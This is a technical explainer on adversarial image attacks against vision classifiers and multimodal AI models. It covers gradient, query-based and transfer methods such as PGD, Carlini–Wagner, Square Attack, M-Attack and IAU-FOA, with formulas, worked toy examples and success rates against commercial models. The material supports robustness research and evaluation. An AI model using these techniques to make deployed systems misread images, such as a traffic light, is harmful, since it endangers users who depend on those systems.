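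At a budget of 8, Omni-Attack produced the chosen wrong answer to 71.8% of picture questions on GPT-4.1 and 15.5% on Claude 3.7. For text, the rates were 25.2% and 4.6%. A model that guessed among four options without seeing the picture would give the chosen wrong answer about 25% of the time. The 71.8% rate on GPT-4.1 is far above that, so the attack did much more than confuse the model.

The kind of test can matter as much as the attack. M-Attack succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-4o when Li and colleagues scored descriptions by similarity. With the same budget, it succeeded 2.8% of the time on GPT-4.1 in the Omni-Attack paper's tests, which used multiple-choice questions. The models differ, and the second figure comes from researchers presenting a rival attack, but neither seems likely to explain so large a gap.

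An earlier paper from a 2025 ICML workshop, *Transferable Visual Adversarial Attacks for Proprietary Multimodal Large Language Models* by Hu, Yu and colleagues, also found text harder to attack. It reports success rates for descriptions of 84.8% on GPT-4o and 47.1% on Claude 3.5 at a budget of 8. For reading text, the rates were only 31% and 24%, even with twice the budget. According to the Omni-Attack summary, text is harder because the CLIP encoders the attack uses to compute its perturbations are weaker at text, and because the high contrast in images of text leaves fewer pixels that a small change can use.

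Misread text needs its own test because the similarity measure can miss it. Li and colleagues told their judge to ignore fine details, so it could rate descriptions of an $18 receipt and a $78 receipt as nearly identical. All the commercial models in these two papers are now old, so the results are more useful for comparing tasks than for estimating how often current models fail.

### Controls for a sound test

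Four controls rule out most of the misleading results described above:

- Clean images. The tester scores the model's answers to the unaltered images in the same way, to see how often an "attack" succeeds without any perturbation. Yuan and colleagues' results for the open model Gemma-3-27B show why this matters. At a threshold of 0.3, three older attacks that reached at most 11% on every other model appeared to succeed 54% to 68% of the time. Gemma's descriptions may simply score above 0.3 against many unrelated pictures, and clean images would show whether they do.
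- Random noise of equal size. If noise within the same budget causes as many failures, the computed pattern is not responsible. In the AdvRobustBench tests, random changes at a budget of 16 had a success rate near zero on GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7.
- A dated model version. Companies update commercial models, so a result for "GPT-4.1" may not hold a few months later. The Omni-Attack paper lists the release it tested, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Settings matter too, and Zhao and colleagues state that they ran the GPT-6 models at low reasoning effort.
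- A judge checked against people. The sample should include answers that the judge marked as failures as well as successes, because checking only the successes measures precision and leaves recall unknown. Zhao and colleagues made a related check on their keywords. For the 100 main targets, keywords written by GPT-6 Astra led to the same verdict as human ones in 87% to 93% of cases, depending on the threshold. This supports using automatic keywords for the other 900 targets, but it does not test whether the judge matched them to the descriptions correctly.

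## How a perturbation is found automatically

Once an attacker has chosen an input, a budget and a failure, a program can search for the perturbation without further help. For an image x with the correct answer y, an untargeted search looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(F(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

The first condition is the perturbation budget, and the second keeps each colour value within the range an image file can store. A targeted search minimises the loss for the chosen wrong answer under the same conditions. If the input combines several kinds of data, such as a picture and a recording, the formulation in Jain and colleagues' survey sets a separate budget for each.

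### One large step

With white-box access, the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss at the original image, g = ∇ₓL. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about Σgᵢδᵢ, a sum of the same form as in the linear model described earlier, with the gradient in place of the weights. The best choice is therefore the one-step attack, δ = ε · sign(g), which is called the fast gradient sign method. It raises the loss by about ε · Σ|gᵢ|.

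For a linear classifier with two classes, the method finds the most damaging change the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images perturbed with ε = 0.25.

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the right direction at the start of a large step may be wrong by the end. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks that are exactly linear within small regions of the input space. It found that an image and its perturbed version lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the attack's direction than along a random one.

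### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write a step as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(F(xᵗ), y)))

Here, α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value.

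A toy model with three grey pixels shows how this works. The pixels have brightnesses of 120, 60 and 200 out of 255, and a, b and c are the changes to them. The model answers "go" if M is above zero and "stop" otherwise, where

M = −3 + 0.3a − 0.2b + 0.1c − 0.04ac

The attacker wants "go", so they maximise M with a budget of 8 and a step size of 5. The gradient of M is (0.3 − 0.04c, −0.2, 0.1 − 0.04a).

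- Step 1: The gradient at the original picture is (0.3, −0.2, 0.1), so the program brightens the first and third pixels by 5 and darkens the second by 5. M rises from −3 to −1, and the model still answers "stop".
- Step 2: The gradient is now (0.1, −0.2, −0.1). Its third entry has changed sign because the effect of the third pixel depends on the first. Another step brings the total changes to 10, −10 and 0, and the projection cuts these to 8, −8 and 0. M is now 1, and the model answers "go".

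The fast gradient sign method would use the whole budget in one step, changing the pixels by 8, −8 and 8. M would be −0.76, and the attack would fail. Two more steps of PGD would darken the third pixel to 192 and raise M to 2.76, the highest value possible within the budget.

In a real network, which is far more complicated, the search could get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss but a much better perturbation exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations but with very similar losses, so an attacker seldom needs a lucky starting point. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though their evidence came from small classifiers of digits and CIFAR-10 pictures.

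### What momentum adds

PGD uses only the latest gradient. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running total instead:

gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The program then steps in the direction sign(gᵗ⁺¹). The factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep, and dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values stops one unusually large gradient from dominating. In the toy example with μ = 1, the third pixel's total is 0.17 after the first gradient and −0.08 after the second. The total only just changes sign, and a weaker reversal would have left it positive. This smoothing steadies the search and can carry it past poor local maxima.

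Dong and colleagues computed untargeted perturbations on Inception v3, an image classifier. The one-step method fooled that model on 72.3% of images, and iterative attacks with and without momentum both reached 100%. On Inception v4, a classifier whose gradients the attacker did not have, the same perturbations succeeded 28.2% of the time with one step, 22.8% with ordinary iteration and 48.8% with momentum. They suggest that ordinary iteration overfits the perturbation to one model. Researchers are still refining the momentum method, for example in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025).

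### Looking for the smallest change

The methods so far fix the budget and look for the most damaging change within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead look for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. In the version for the L2 norm, their program minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

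Zᵢ is the logit for label i. The first term penalises large changes, while the second penalises any label that outscores the target. Once the target leads by κ, the second term stops falling and the program can lower the total only by shrinking the change. The attack rarely succeeds if the constant c is too small and makes a bigger change than necessary if c is too large, so the program finds a suitable value by binary search.

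In the toy example, the smallest whole-number change that produces "go" is 6, −4 and −3. Its L2 norm is 7.8, compared with 11.3 for the result of the two PGD steps. But M is only 0.02, so almost any disturbance could undo the attack. A larger κ gives a safer margin but requires a larger change.

Carlini and Wagner also compared seven versions of the second term. The worst was cross-entropy, the most common loss in earlier work, and the best produced changes about a third as large. Against defensive distillation, a training method that had reduced the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, their attack succeeded on every image they tried. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, explain that distillation pushes a network's output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the usual loss almost vanishes. The network is still easy to fool,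 but the gradient no longer indicates which changes would fool it, a problem researchers call gradient masking. Carlini and Wagner avoided it by using the logits, which still respond to small changes.

The Carlini–Wagner attack's precision takes a lot of computation. On one ImageNet classifier, Brendel and colleagues counted about 16,000 forward passes and as many backward passes per image. DeepFool, an untargeted attack that also looks for small changes, needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes.

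### What to optimise in a multimodal model

These algorithms need only a loss and its gradient, so they also work on multimodal models. The attacker has to choose the loss.

An output objective measures how likely the model is to produce particular words. For an answer with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, the usual loss is −Σ log p(tⱼ | image, prompt, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁), which is small when that exact answer is likely. The gradient has to pass back through the language model, the connector and the encoder.

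NVIDIA's traffic light demonstration, described at the start, used a simpler version with one token. PGD lowered the logit for "stop" relative to the logit for "go" without changing the prompt. PaliGemma 2 always output its highest-scoring token, so its answer depended directly on the logits.

The gains shrank quickly, much as Mądry and colleagues had observed in classifiers. The logit for "go" gained 5.5 on the logit for "stop" between steps 4 and 8, but only 0.3 between steps 16 and 20. Most of the change between steps 4 and 20 came from suppressing the right answer, as the logit for "stop" fell by 7.6 while the logit for "go" rose by only 1.9. The demonstration used one picture and one prompt, so it proves that the attack is possible but gives no success rate.

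NVIDIA also limited the attack to a patch on the image, to simulate an attacker who controls only a sticker or a banner advertisement in a screenshot. The search is the same except that δ must be zero outside the patch. The resulting patches worked only when they were placed exactly, to the pixel.

An output objective gives precise control but ties the perturbation to one model and one prompt. NVIDIA's loss doesn't measure whether the change also works when the user asks "what colour is the light?". An attacker who doesn't know the question can add up the losses for several likely prompts, but each extra prompt requires more computation.

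An embedding objective avoids this problem. The attacker picks a target image and minimises the distance between its embedding and that of the perturbed image, D(E(x + δ), E(x_target)). The encoder usually processes the image separately from the prompt, so the perturbation does not depend on the prompt. The target can also be text if the encoder was trained on captions. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and treats the similarities as a classifier's logits, so it can apply PGD, momentum and the Carlini–Wagner attack almost unchanged.

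*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) tested an embedding objective on four open models. The encoders hold 1.6% to 18% of the models' parameters, so each step needs much less computation than one through the whole model. The targeted attack used 1,000 randomly paired images and 50 steps. The untargeted attack pushed the embedding away from its original position. A small language model judged whether each description matched the target or, for untargeted attacks, differed from the original description. The table shows the results at ε = 0.05, or about 13 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

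| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 93.0% | 2.0% |

An attacker with full access to the encoder could easily change what a model described but still struggled to control the new description. Quadrupling the budget raised targeted success on Qwen2.5-VL to 25.0% but left Phi-3.5-Vision at 1.6%. One likely reason is that the loss measures only the distance between embeddings, and a perturbation can reduce that distance without bringing the embedding close enough to produce the intended description.

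Zini and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible, which is doubtful in view of the ratings that Panebianco et al. collected at the same budget.

### Searching with scores instead of gradients

An attacker without the weights cannot run backpropagation but can still try changes to the input and observe the effect. This is easier when the system returns a probability or confidence score for each label, as many image classifiers do, because the attacker can then detect even slight progress.

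The simplest way to estimate a gradient is to nudge one pixel value at a time and record how the score changes. For Inception v3, whose input has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, a single estimate would take at least that many queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, nudge all the values at once in random directions uᵢ:

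∇P(x) ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

P is the probability of the target label, and σ is the size of the nudge. Each pair of queries measures the slope in one direction, and averaging over n directions gives an estimate of the gradient, which the program uses in PGD. The estimate is noisy, but PGD works as long as the direction usually raises the score.

Other methods don't use the gradient. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes one that picks a random direction, tries adding and subtracting a small step along it, and keeps whichever change helps the attack. The program is fewer than 20 lines of code.

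*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) first adds thin vertical stripes to the picture, changing each colour value by the full budget, ε. At each later step it picks a square at random, sets the change in each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε, and keeps the result only if the score for the right label falls relative to the others. The squares shrink over time. Against three ImageNet classifiers at ε = 0.05, the attack needed an average of 197, 73 and 31 queries and failed on at most 0.3% of images. On the third classifier the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were usually enough.

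When the program changed scattered pixels instead of squares, the average number of queries on the second classifier rose from 73 to 339. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the small square filters in such networks, which respond most strongly when neighbouring pixels change together. The query counts may therefore differ for the Vision Transformers in multimodal models.

Searching without gradients can also succeed where gradients are misleading. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist L∞ attacks. Under L2 attacks, its accuracy was 59.8% after PGD with 100 restarts but only 16.7% after the Square Attack, which uses no gradients. This result does not contradict their conjecture about PGD, which covers only attacks that use gradients.

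### Searching with answers alone

Some systems return only a label. The program then has no score to improve and learns only whether each attempt succeeded.

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced, starts from an image that already produces the wrong answer. This can be random noise or, for a targeted attack, a picture of the target. The program moves the image slightly in a random direction without changing its distance from the original image, then takes a small step towards the original. It keeps the result only if the answer is still wrong. Repeating these steps moves the image along the boundary between right and wrong answers, and it gradually looks more like the original.

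On one ImageNet classifier, the search took about 1.2 million queries per image before it stopped making progress, although far fewer were enough to find a change that people would hardly notice. Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial recognition services from Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the name that each service returned. The attack worked, but most of the changes were much larger than on research models, and some left slightly visible noise.

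*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) also uses the failed attempts. From a point on the boundary, the program tries many small random moves, reverses those that give a right answer, and averages them all. This average approximates the direction of the gradient. The program takes a step in that direction, then uses binary search to return to the boundary at a point closer to the original. The method needs significantly fewer queries than the Boundary Attack.

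Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues computed a substitute score by adding random noise to an image many times and recording how often the target label appeared. They attacked the same classifier with the same budget each time, so their results show how much each kind of feedback helps an attacker.

| Attack | What the system returns | Goal | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Scores for all labels | Any wrong label | 31 to 197 (average) |
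| Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues | Probabilities for all labels | Chosen label | 11,550 (median) |
| Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues | Top label and its probability | Chosen label | 49,624 (median) |
| Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues | Top label only | Chosen label | 2.7 million (median) |
| Boundary Attack | Top label only | Any wrong label, smallest change | 1.2 million (average) |

Hiding the scores multiplied the number of queries by more than 200. In 2019, according to Chen and colleagues, Google's image recognition service accepted 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, 11,550 queries take about six minutes and 2.7 million take 25 hours. The operator may also notice a long series of nearly identical pictures.

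Multimodal assistants that return only text make the search harder still. Suppose a model describes a picture as "a red traffic light at a junction". A slight change to the picture might lower the probability of "red" from 95% to 94%, but the model will probably return the same sentence. Without seeing the probability, the attacker cannot tell a helpful change from a useless one. When the sentence changes, the cause may be random sampling, so the attacker may have to repeat each query. The attacker also needs a program to judge whether a new sentence means something different.

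Attackers can recover part of the missing signal by measuring how similar each description is to the one they want, which gives a graded but coarse and noisy score. If the interface also returns word probabilities, the score-based methods become usable again.

There is little recent research on query attacks against multimodal models. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) describes work on black-box attacks against vision-language models as at an early stage, with few methods, some of which need many queries. Its method perturbs both the image and the text so that a system matches the image with the wrong text and the text with the wrong image. This is a different task from making an assistant misdescribe a picture.

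Starting from a perturbation computed on other models can greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues needed about 20,000 queries for one targeted example against Google Cloud Vision. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports changing the service's top label for 91% of images with an average of 2.9 queries. The attack computed the perturbations on 20 surrogate models and used the queries only to adjust them. This second task was easier because any wrong label counted, but the attack also did most of its search on models that the attacker could run privately.

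## Transfer from open models to closed ones

An attacker who cannot compute gradients on a closed model can compute a perturbation on an open model and send the perturbed image to the closed one. If the perturbation works there too, it has transferred. All the success rates given so far for GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models come from transfer attacks.

### What transfer measures

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, define transferability as the ability of adversarial examples generated on a surrogate model to fool a victim model, meaning the model under attack. To express this as a number, let δᵢ be the perturbation that a method computes for image xᵢ on surrogate S. The transfer rate to victim V is

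T(S → V) = (1/n) · Σ 1[V(xᵢ + δᵢ) fails in the way the attacker wanted]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The victim plays no part until δᵢ is final. An attacker who adjusts δᵢ after seeing the victim's answers is running a query attack.

Transfer between two models therefore depends on the attack method, the perturbation budget and the type of failure. It also depends on which of the two models the perturbation is computed on. Zhao, Li and colleagues measured how well perturbations computed on one encoder carried over to the embeddings of another. For one pair of encoders, the score was 0.25 in one direction and 0.10 in the other.

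Targeted attacks transfer less often than untargeted ones. *Chain of Attack* (2024) found that it is much easier to make large vision-language models give unrelated answers than to make them give a chosen one. An untargeted attack only has to move the image away from its correct place in the victim's representation. A targeted attack also requires the surrogate and the victim to represent the target similarly.

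### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

A perturbation computed on one model can work on another if the two models' gradients have the same sign for most pixel values. For a small change δ, the attacker's objective on the victim changes by about Σgᵢδᵢ, where g is the victim's gradient. The attacker doesn't know g, so they change each pixel value by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of the surrogate's gradient. Each change helps the attack where the two gradients have the same sign and hurts it where they don't. If the signs agree for a share p of the values, and the entries of g are of similar size, the attack has about 2p − 1 times the effect it would have with full access.

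In the earlier example with a 224 by 224 pixel picture, a perturbation with every sign correct moved the score by 4.7, while one with random signs moved it by about 0.01. If the surrogate's gradient has the right sign for only 55% of the values, the score still moves by 0.47, about 40 times as much as with random signs. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that link transfer to similar gradients and to smoother models.

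One likely reason separately trained models have similar gradients is that they learn the same features. The CIFAR-10 experiment by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues supports this. A second network could learn from the patterns in perturbations computed on the first, so those patterns came from the data and were not peculiar to one network.

Li and colleagues assume that vision-language models share features in the same way. They compute each perturbation on several surrogates at once, which favours features that all the surrogates use. Using a single surrogate instead cut the success rate by about 40%. This result fits their hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because using several surrogates would also help if it only averaged out the quirks of each one.

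Perturbations also transfer better between models with similar architectures. Wang and colleagues computed untargeted perturbations on ResNet-50, a convolutional network (one that applies small filters across the whole picture). With the momentum method, these perturbations fooled three other convolutional networks 50% of the time on average, but four transformers only 23% of the time. A newer method, GRA, raised the averages to 83% for the convolutional networks and 63% for the transformers. All eight networks recognise the same ImageNet categories, so the gap probably reflects their design more than their training data.

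The most direct evidence of transfer between multimodal models comes from systems that share an encoder. *Robust CLIP* (2024) tested two open systems, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, that used the same CLIP encoder with different language models and connectors. Images perturbed at ε = 4 to spoil one system's captions also spoiled the other's. The attack stopped working when the target system used a CLIP encoder trained to resist perturbations, which suggests that it transferred because of the shared encoder. But the replacement encoder was harder to fool in general, so the test doesn't show that a different ordinary encoder would also have stopped the attack.

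The evidence on training data is weaker. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) found partial transfer between models trained on overlapping data, but those models also started from identical weights. Outsiders can't run such a test on commercial models because the training data is secret.

However, the image that the attacker alters can be unlike typical training data. Zhao, Li and colleagues applied M-Attack-V2 to chest X-rays and satellite pictures, using the same target images as before. The attack succeeded on Claude 3.7 with 83% of the X-rays and 73% of the satellite pictures, compared with 67% of ordinary photographs.

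### Matching one embedding

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AttackVLM, the first targeted transfer attack on these models. The attacker writes a description, such as "a sea otter with a pearl earring", and a text-to-image generator draws it. An open encoder turns this picture into a single embedding that summarises the whole image. PGD then changes the original photograph to move its embedding towards the generated picture's.

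A simpler option is to match the embedding of the description itself instead of the drawing. On one CLIP surrogate, this gave a similarity to the target text of 0.57, compared with 0.30 for matching the drawing. But matching the drawing worked better on the victim models. The table shows how similar the victims' answers were to the target text at ε = 8.

| Victim | Clean image | Matching the text | Matching the drawing |
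|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LLaVA | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

These are similarity scores, not success rates, and even answers to clean images score about 0.4. Zhao, Pang and colleagues conclude that matching the text directly overfits the perturbation to the surrogate, and they warn that transfer depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and the victim are. The attack had almost no effect on LLaVA even though LLaVA's own encoder is a CLIP model, which shows that a loose resemblance is not enough.

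When Zhao, Pang and colleagues used the transferred image as the starting point for a query attack, the scores rose to 0.54 for LLaVA and 0.85 for BLIP. Without queries, AttackVLM almost never works on recent commercial models. Its best result on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 3%, even at ε = 16.

### Flatter optima and altered frequencies

In 2023, researchers tested Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, with an attack called SSA-CWA. The attack combines two ways of making a perturbation less dependent on the surrogates.

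The first way to improve transfer is to look for a flat optimum, meaning a perturbation that keeps most of its score when the model changes slightly. A perturbation that scores 8 on the surrogate and falls to 7 after such a change is a better choice than one that scores 10 and falls to 2, because the victim is a different model. SSA-CWA looks for flat optima on several surrogates together.

The second is to vary the image's frequencies. An image can be written as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and the attack randomly changes the strength of these patterns before computing each gradient. This has a similar effect to using additional surrogates.

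According to Li and colleagues, SSA-CWA succeeded on 22% of the images in the Bard tests, and Bard rejected another 5%. The attack succeeded less often on newer models at ε = 16, with rates of 9% on GPT-4o and 11% on GPT-6 Astra.

### Matching random crops

Li and colleagues found that when these earlier attacks failed, the perturbations looked much like uniform noise, without recognisable shapes or details. Their 2025 method, M-Attack, is designed to put details of the target into the perturbation.

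At each step, M-Attack takes a random crop of the image under attack, enlarges it to full size and compares its embedding with that of a random crop of the target image. It then changes the pixels in the first crop to make the embeddings more similar. Over many steps, different parts of the image take on different details of the target. The clearest shapes form in the centre because most crops include it.

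Matching the whole image to the whole target brought the embeddings closest together on the surrogates but had the lowest success rate on the commercial models. With AttackVLM, too, the best surrogate score did not give the best transfer. Cropping probably helps because the perturbation has to work in many crops, so it can't rely on the exact position of every pixel as one computed on the whole image can.

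Two further comparisons support this explanation. Cropping the image under attack was essential, while cropping the target made little difference. Rotating or shifting the image also worked fairly well, but changing only its colours did not.

At ε = 16, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5. None of the four earlier attacks in the same comparison exceeded 48% on any model tested.

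### Matching local patterns

Random crops determine by chance which part of the image the attack compares with which part of the target. FOA-Attack (2025) instead groups each image's patch embeddings into a few clusters and pairs the clusters across the two images. It also still matches the summary embeddings.

The pairing uses optimal transport, a method for moving quantities from one set of places to another over the least total distance. Here, the distance between clusters i and j is cᵢⱼ = 1 − Sᵢⱼ, where Sᵢⱼ is their cosine similarity. The method looks for the plan P that minimises ΣPᵢⱼcᵢⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ is the amount moved from cluster i to cluster j and every cluster has the same total amount.

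Suppose the original photograph shows a cat on a sofa and the target shows a dog on a beach. The similarities are 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.1 for cat and beach, 0.2 for sofa and dog, and 0.3 for sofa and beach. Each cluster has a weight of 0.5, and the distance between two clusters is one minus their similarity. Pairing the cat with the dog and the sofa with the beach gives a total distance of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45, while the opposite pairing gives 0.85. The attack uses the pairing with the smaller total, so it makes the cat more like the dog and the sofa more like the beach.

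The sofa and the beach are a poor match, but the plan gives them as much weight as the cat and the dog. Jia and colleagues argue that forced matches like this can pull the perturbation towards chance similarities found only in the surrogate. Their October 2026 follow-up, IAU-FOA, lets poorly matched clusters move less than their full amount. It divides each cluster's best similarity by the average, which gives 0.8 / 0.55 = 1.45 for the cat and 0.3 / 0.55 = 0.55 for the sofa. The penalty for departing from the full amount is proportional to this ratio, so leaving the sofa unmatched incurs a smaller penalty than leaving the cat unmatched.

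IAU-FOA also computes gradients on copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance, and gives more weight to surrogates on which the match is improving. On six commercial models, its average success rate was 85.5%. Removing one part at a time shows how much each contributes:

- Without the brightness and colour changes, the rate was 67.5%.
- Without local matching, it was 69.2%.
- With equal weights for all surrogates, it was 80.0%.
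- With ordinary optimal transport in place of the flexible version, it was 81.2%.

The flexible matching that distinguishes IAU-FOA from its predecessor therefore adds only about four points, much less than the simple colour changes do. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that colour changes alone transfer poorly, because they tested colour changes in place of cropping.

Jia and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, optimal transport improves an attack on the victim more than matching all clusters equally. One condition is that pulling the right clusters together on the surrogate also helps on the victim, so the proof assumes part of what a theory of transfer would have to explain. The proof also covers only ordinary optimal transport.

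### Averaging over crops

Zhao, Li and colleagues found a flaw in M-Attack. Two crops that shared most of their pixels produced almost orthogonal, or nearly unrelated, gradients, although they should have led to similar changes in those pixels. With a fixed target, the cosine similarity of the gradients fell below 0.1 once the crops' shared area was less than 80% of the total area they covered.

A Vision Transformer can give inconsistent gradients for two strongly overlapping crops because it cuts each crop into a fixed grid of patches. If the patches are 14 pixels wide and the second crop starts 5 pixels further right, a pixel that was tenth in its row of the patch is now fifth. The matrix that converts patches into vectors has a separate weight for each position, so the same pixel now affects the model through different weights. The contents of every patch also change, so the attention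 layers combine the patches differently, which changes the gradients further. In addition, a few pixels in each patch have far larger gradients than the rest, and even a small shift moves these peaks to other pixels. In ResNet-50, which applies the same filters everywhere, the gradients of strongly overlapping crops stayed consistent.

M-Attack also crops the target, which adds a second disturbance by changing the goal at every step. The similarity between successive gradients was then close to zero.

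M-Attack-V2 computes the gradients of several crops at each step and averages them. Zhao, Li and colleagues write the gradient of crop k as μ + ξₖ, where μ is the part that all crops share and ξₖ is specific to one crop. Averaging keeps μ and reduces the rest. If σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient and ρ̄ is the average correlation between the crop-specific parts, the variance of an average over K crops is at most

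σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρ̄σ²

The first term shrinks as K grows, but the second approaches ρ̄σ². The table shows the bound for σ² = 1.

| Crops averaged | ρ̄ = 0 | ρ̄ = 0.1 | ρ̄ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

For ten crops and ρ̄ = 0.1, the bound is 1/10 + 9/10 × 0.1 = 0.19. If ρ̄ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of crops only halves the variance. Averaging works well when the crop-specific parts are nearly unrelated, so it benefits from the sensitivity to small shifts that makes single crops unreliable.

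A rough calculation shows how much averaging helps. Suppose μ has a squared length of 0.025, σ² is 1 and the crop-specific parts are uncorrelated. Two single-crop gradients then have a similarity of about 0.025 / 1.025 = 0.02, and two averages over ten crops have a similarity of about 0.025 / 0.125 = 0.2. Zhao, Li and colleagues measured a similar rise, from near zero for M-Attack to around 0.2 for M-Attack-V2.

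M-Attack-V2 also keeps the goal steadier by replacing drastic crops of the target image with mild changes and adding a few similar pictures. Removing both the averaging and the extra pictures lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points on GPT-6 Astra and 26 on GPT-6 Luna.

### Results on commercial models

The table shows targeted success rates at ε = 16 from Zhao, Li and colleagues' main comparison, which uses 100 image pairs.

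| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (best version) | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| SSA-CWA | 11% | 12% | 17% |
| AnyAttack | 28% | 19% | 31% |
| M-Attack | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| FOA-Attack | 44% | 45% | 87% |
| MPCAttack | 48% | 38% | 98% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60% | 61% | 97% |
| M-Attack-V2, more varied surrogates | 73% | 75% | 99% |

AnyAttack trains a network to produce perturbations directly. MPCAttack, from 2026, combines surrogates trained in different ways instead of relying only on encoders trained with captions. Adding two surrogates of other kinds to M-Attack-V2 raised its success rate by 13 points on GPT-6 Astra and 14 on GPT-6.1 Sol. This is consistent with the idea that varied surrogates steer the search towards features that many models share.

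Transfer depends on the attack method as well as the surrogates. With the same surrogates as MPCAttack, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 74% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 62% on GPT-6.1 Sol, at least 24 points more than MPCAttack on each. Both succeeded 98% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

M-Attack-V2 also came first in the larger test on 1,000 image pairs, with 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 61% on GPT-6 Luna. That test did not include MPCAttack.

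Letting a model reason about the image gave little protection. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98% of the time on OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of a picture while it reasons. In one case, o3's reasoning flagged the centre of the image as uncertain and o3 inspected it more closely, but its final answer still resembled the target. On GPT-5, the success rate was 100% at low reasoning effort, 96% at medium and 99% at high. Li and colleagues suggest that results were similar on earlier models because the reasoning takes place in text, after the same vision components have processed the image. Inspecting the same perturbed pixels more closely may therefore not correct the mistake.

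### How the generations compare

Newer models are not consistently harder to attack. OpenAI's models became more resistant between GPT-5 and GPT-6, while Anthropic's became less resistant between Claude 3.7 and Sonnet 5.5. This holds for both attacks in the table.

| Attack | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 93–98% | 40% | 37% | 85% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 96–100% | 60% | 67% | 97% |

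GPT-4o judged the older models' answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol judged those of the newer ones. The researchers also turned off random sampling for the older models but left the newer ones at their default settings. A stricter judge could explain part of the fall from GPT-5 to GPT-6, but not the rise for Claude, because it would have lowered Claude's result too.

Jia and colleagues provide a check, using 1,000 image pairs per model and GPT-4o as the only judge. Their success rates are lower because they required a similarity score of at least 0.5, rather than above 0.3.

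| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38% | 39% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 45% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32% | 32% | 61% |
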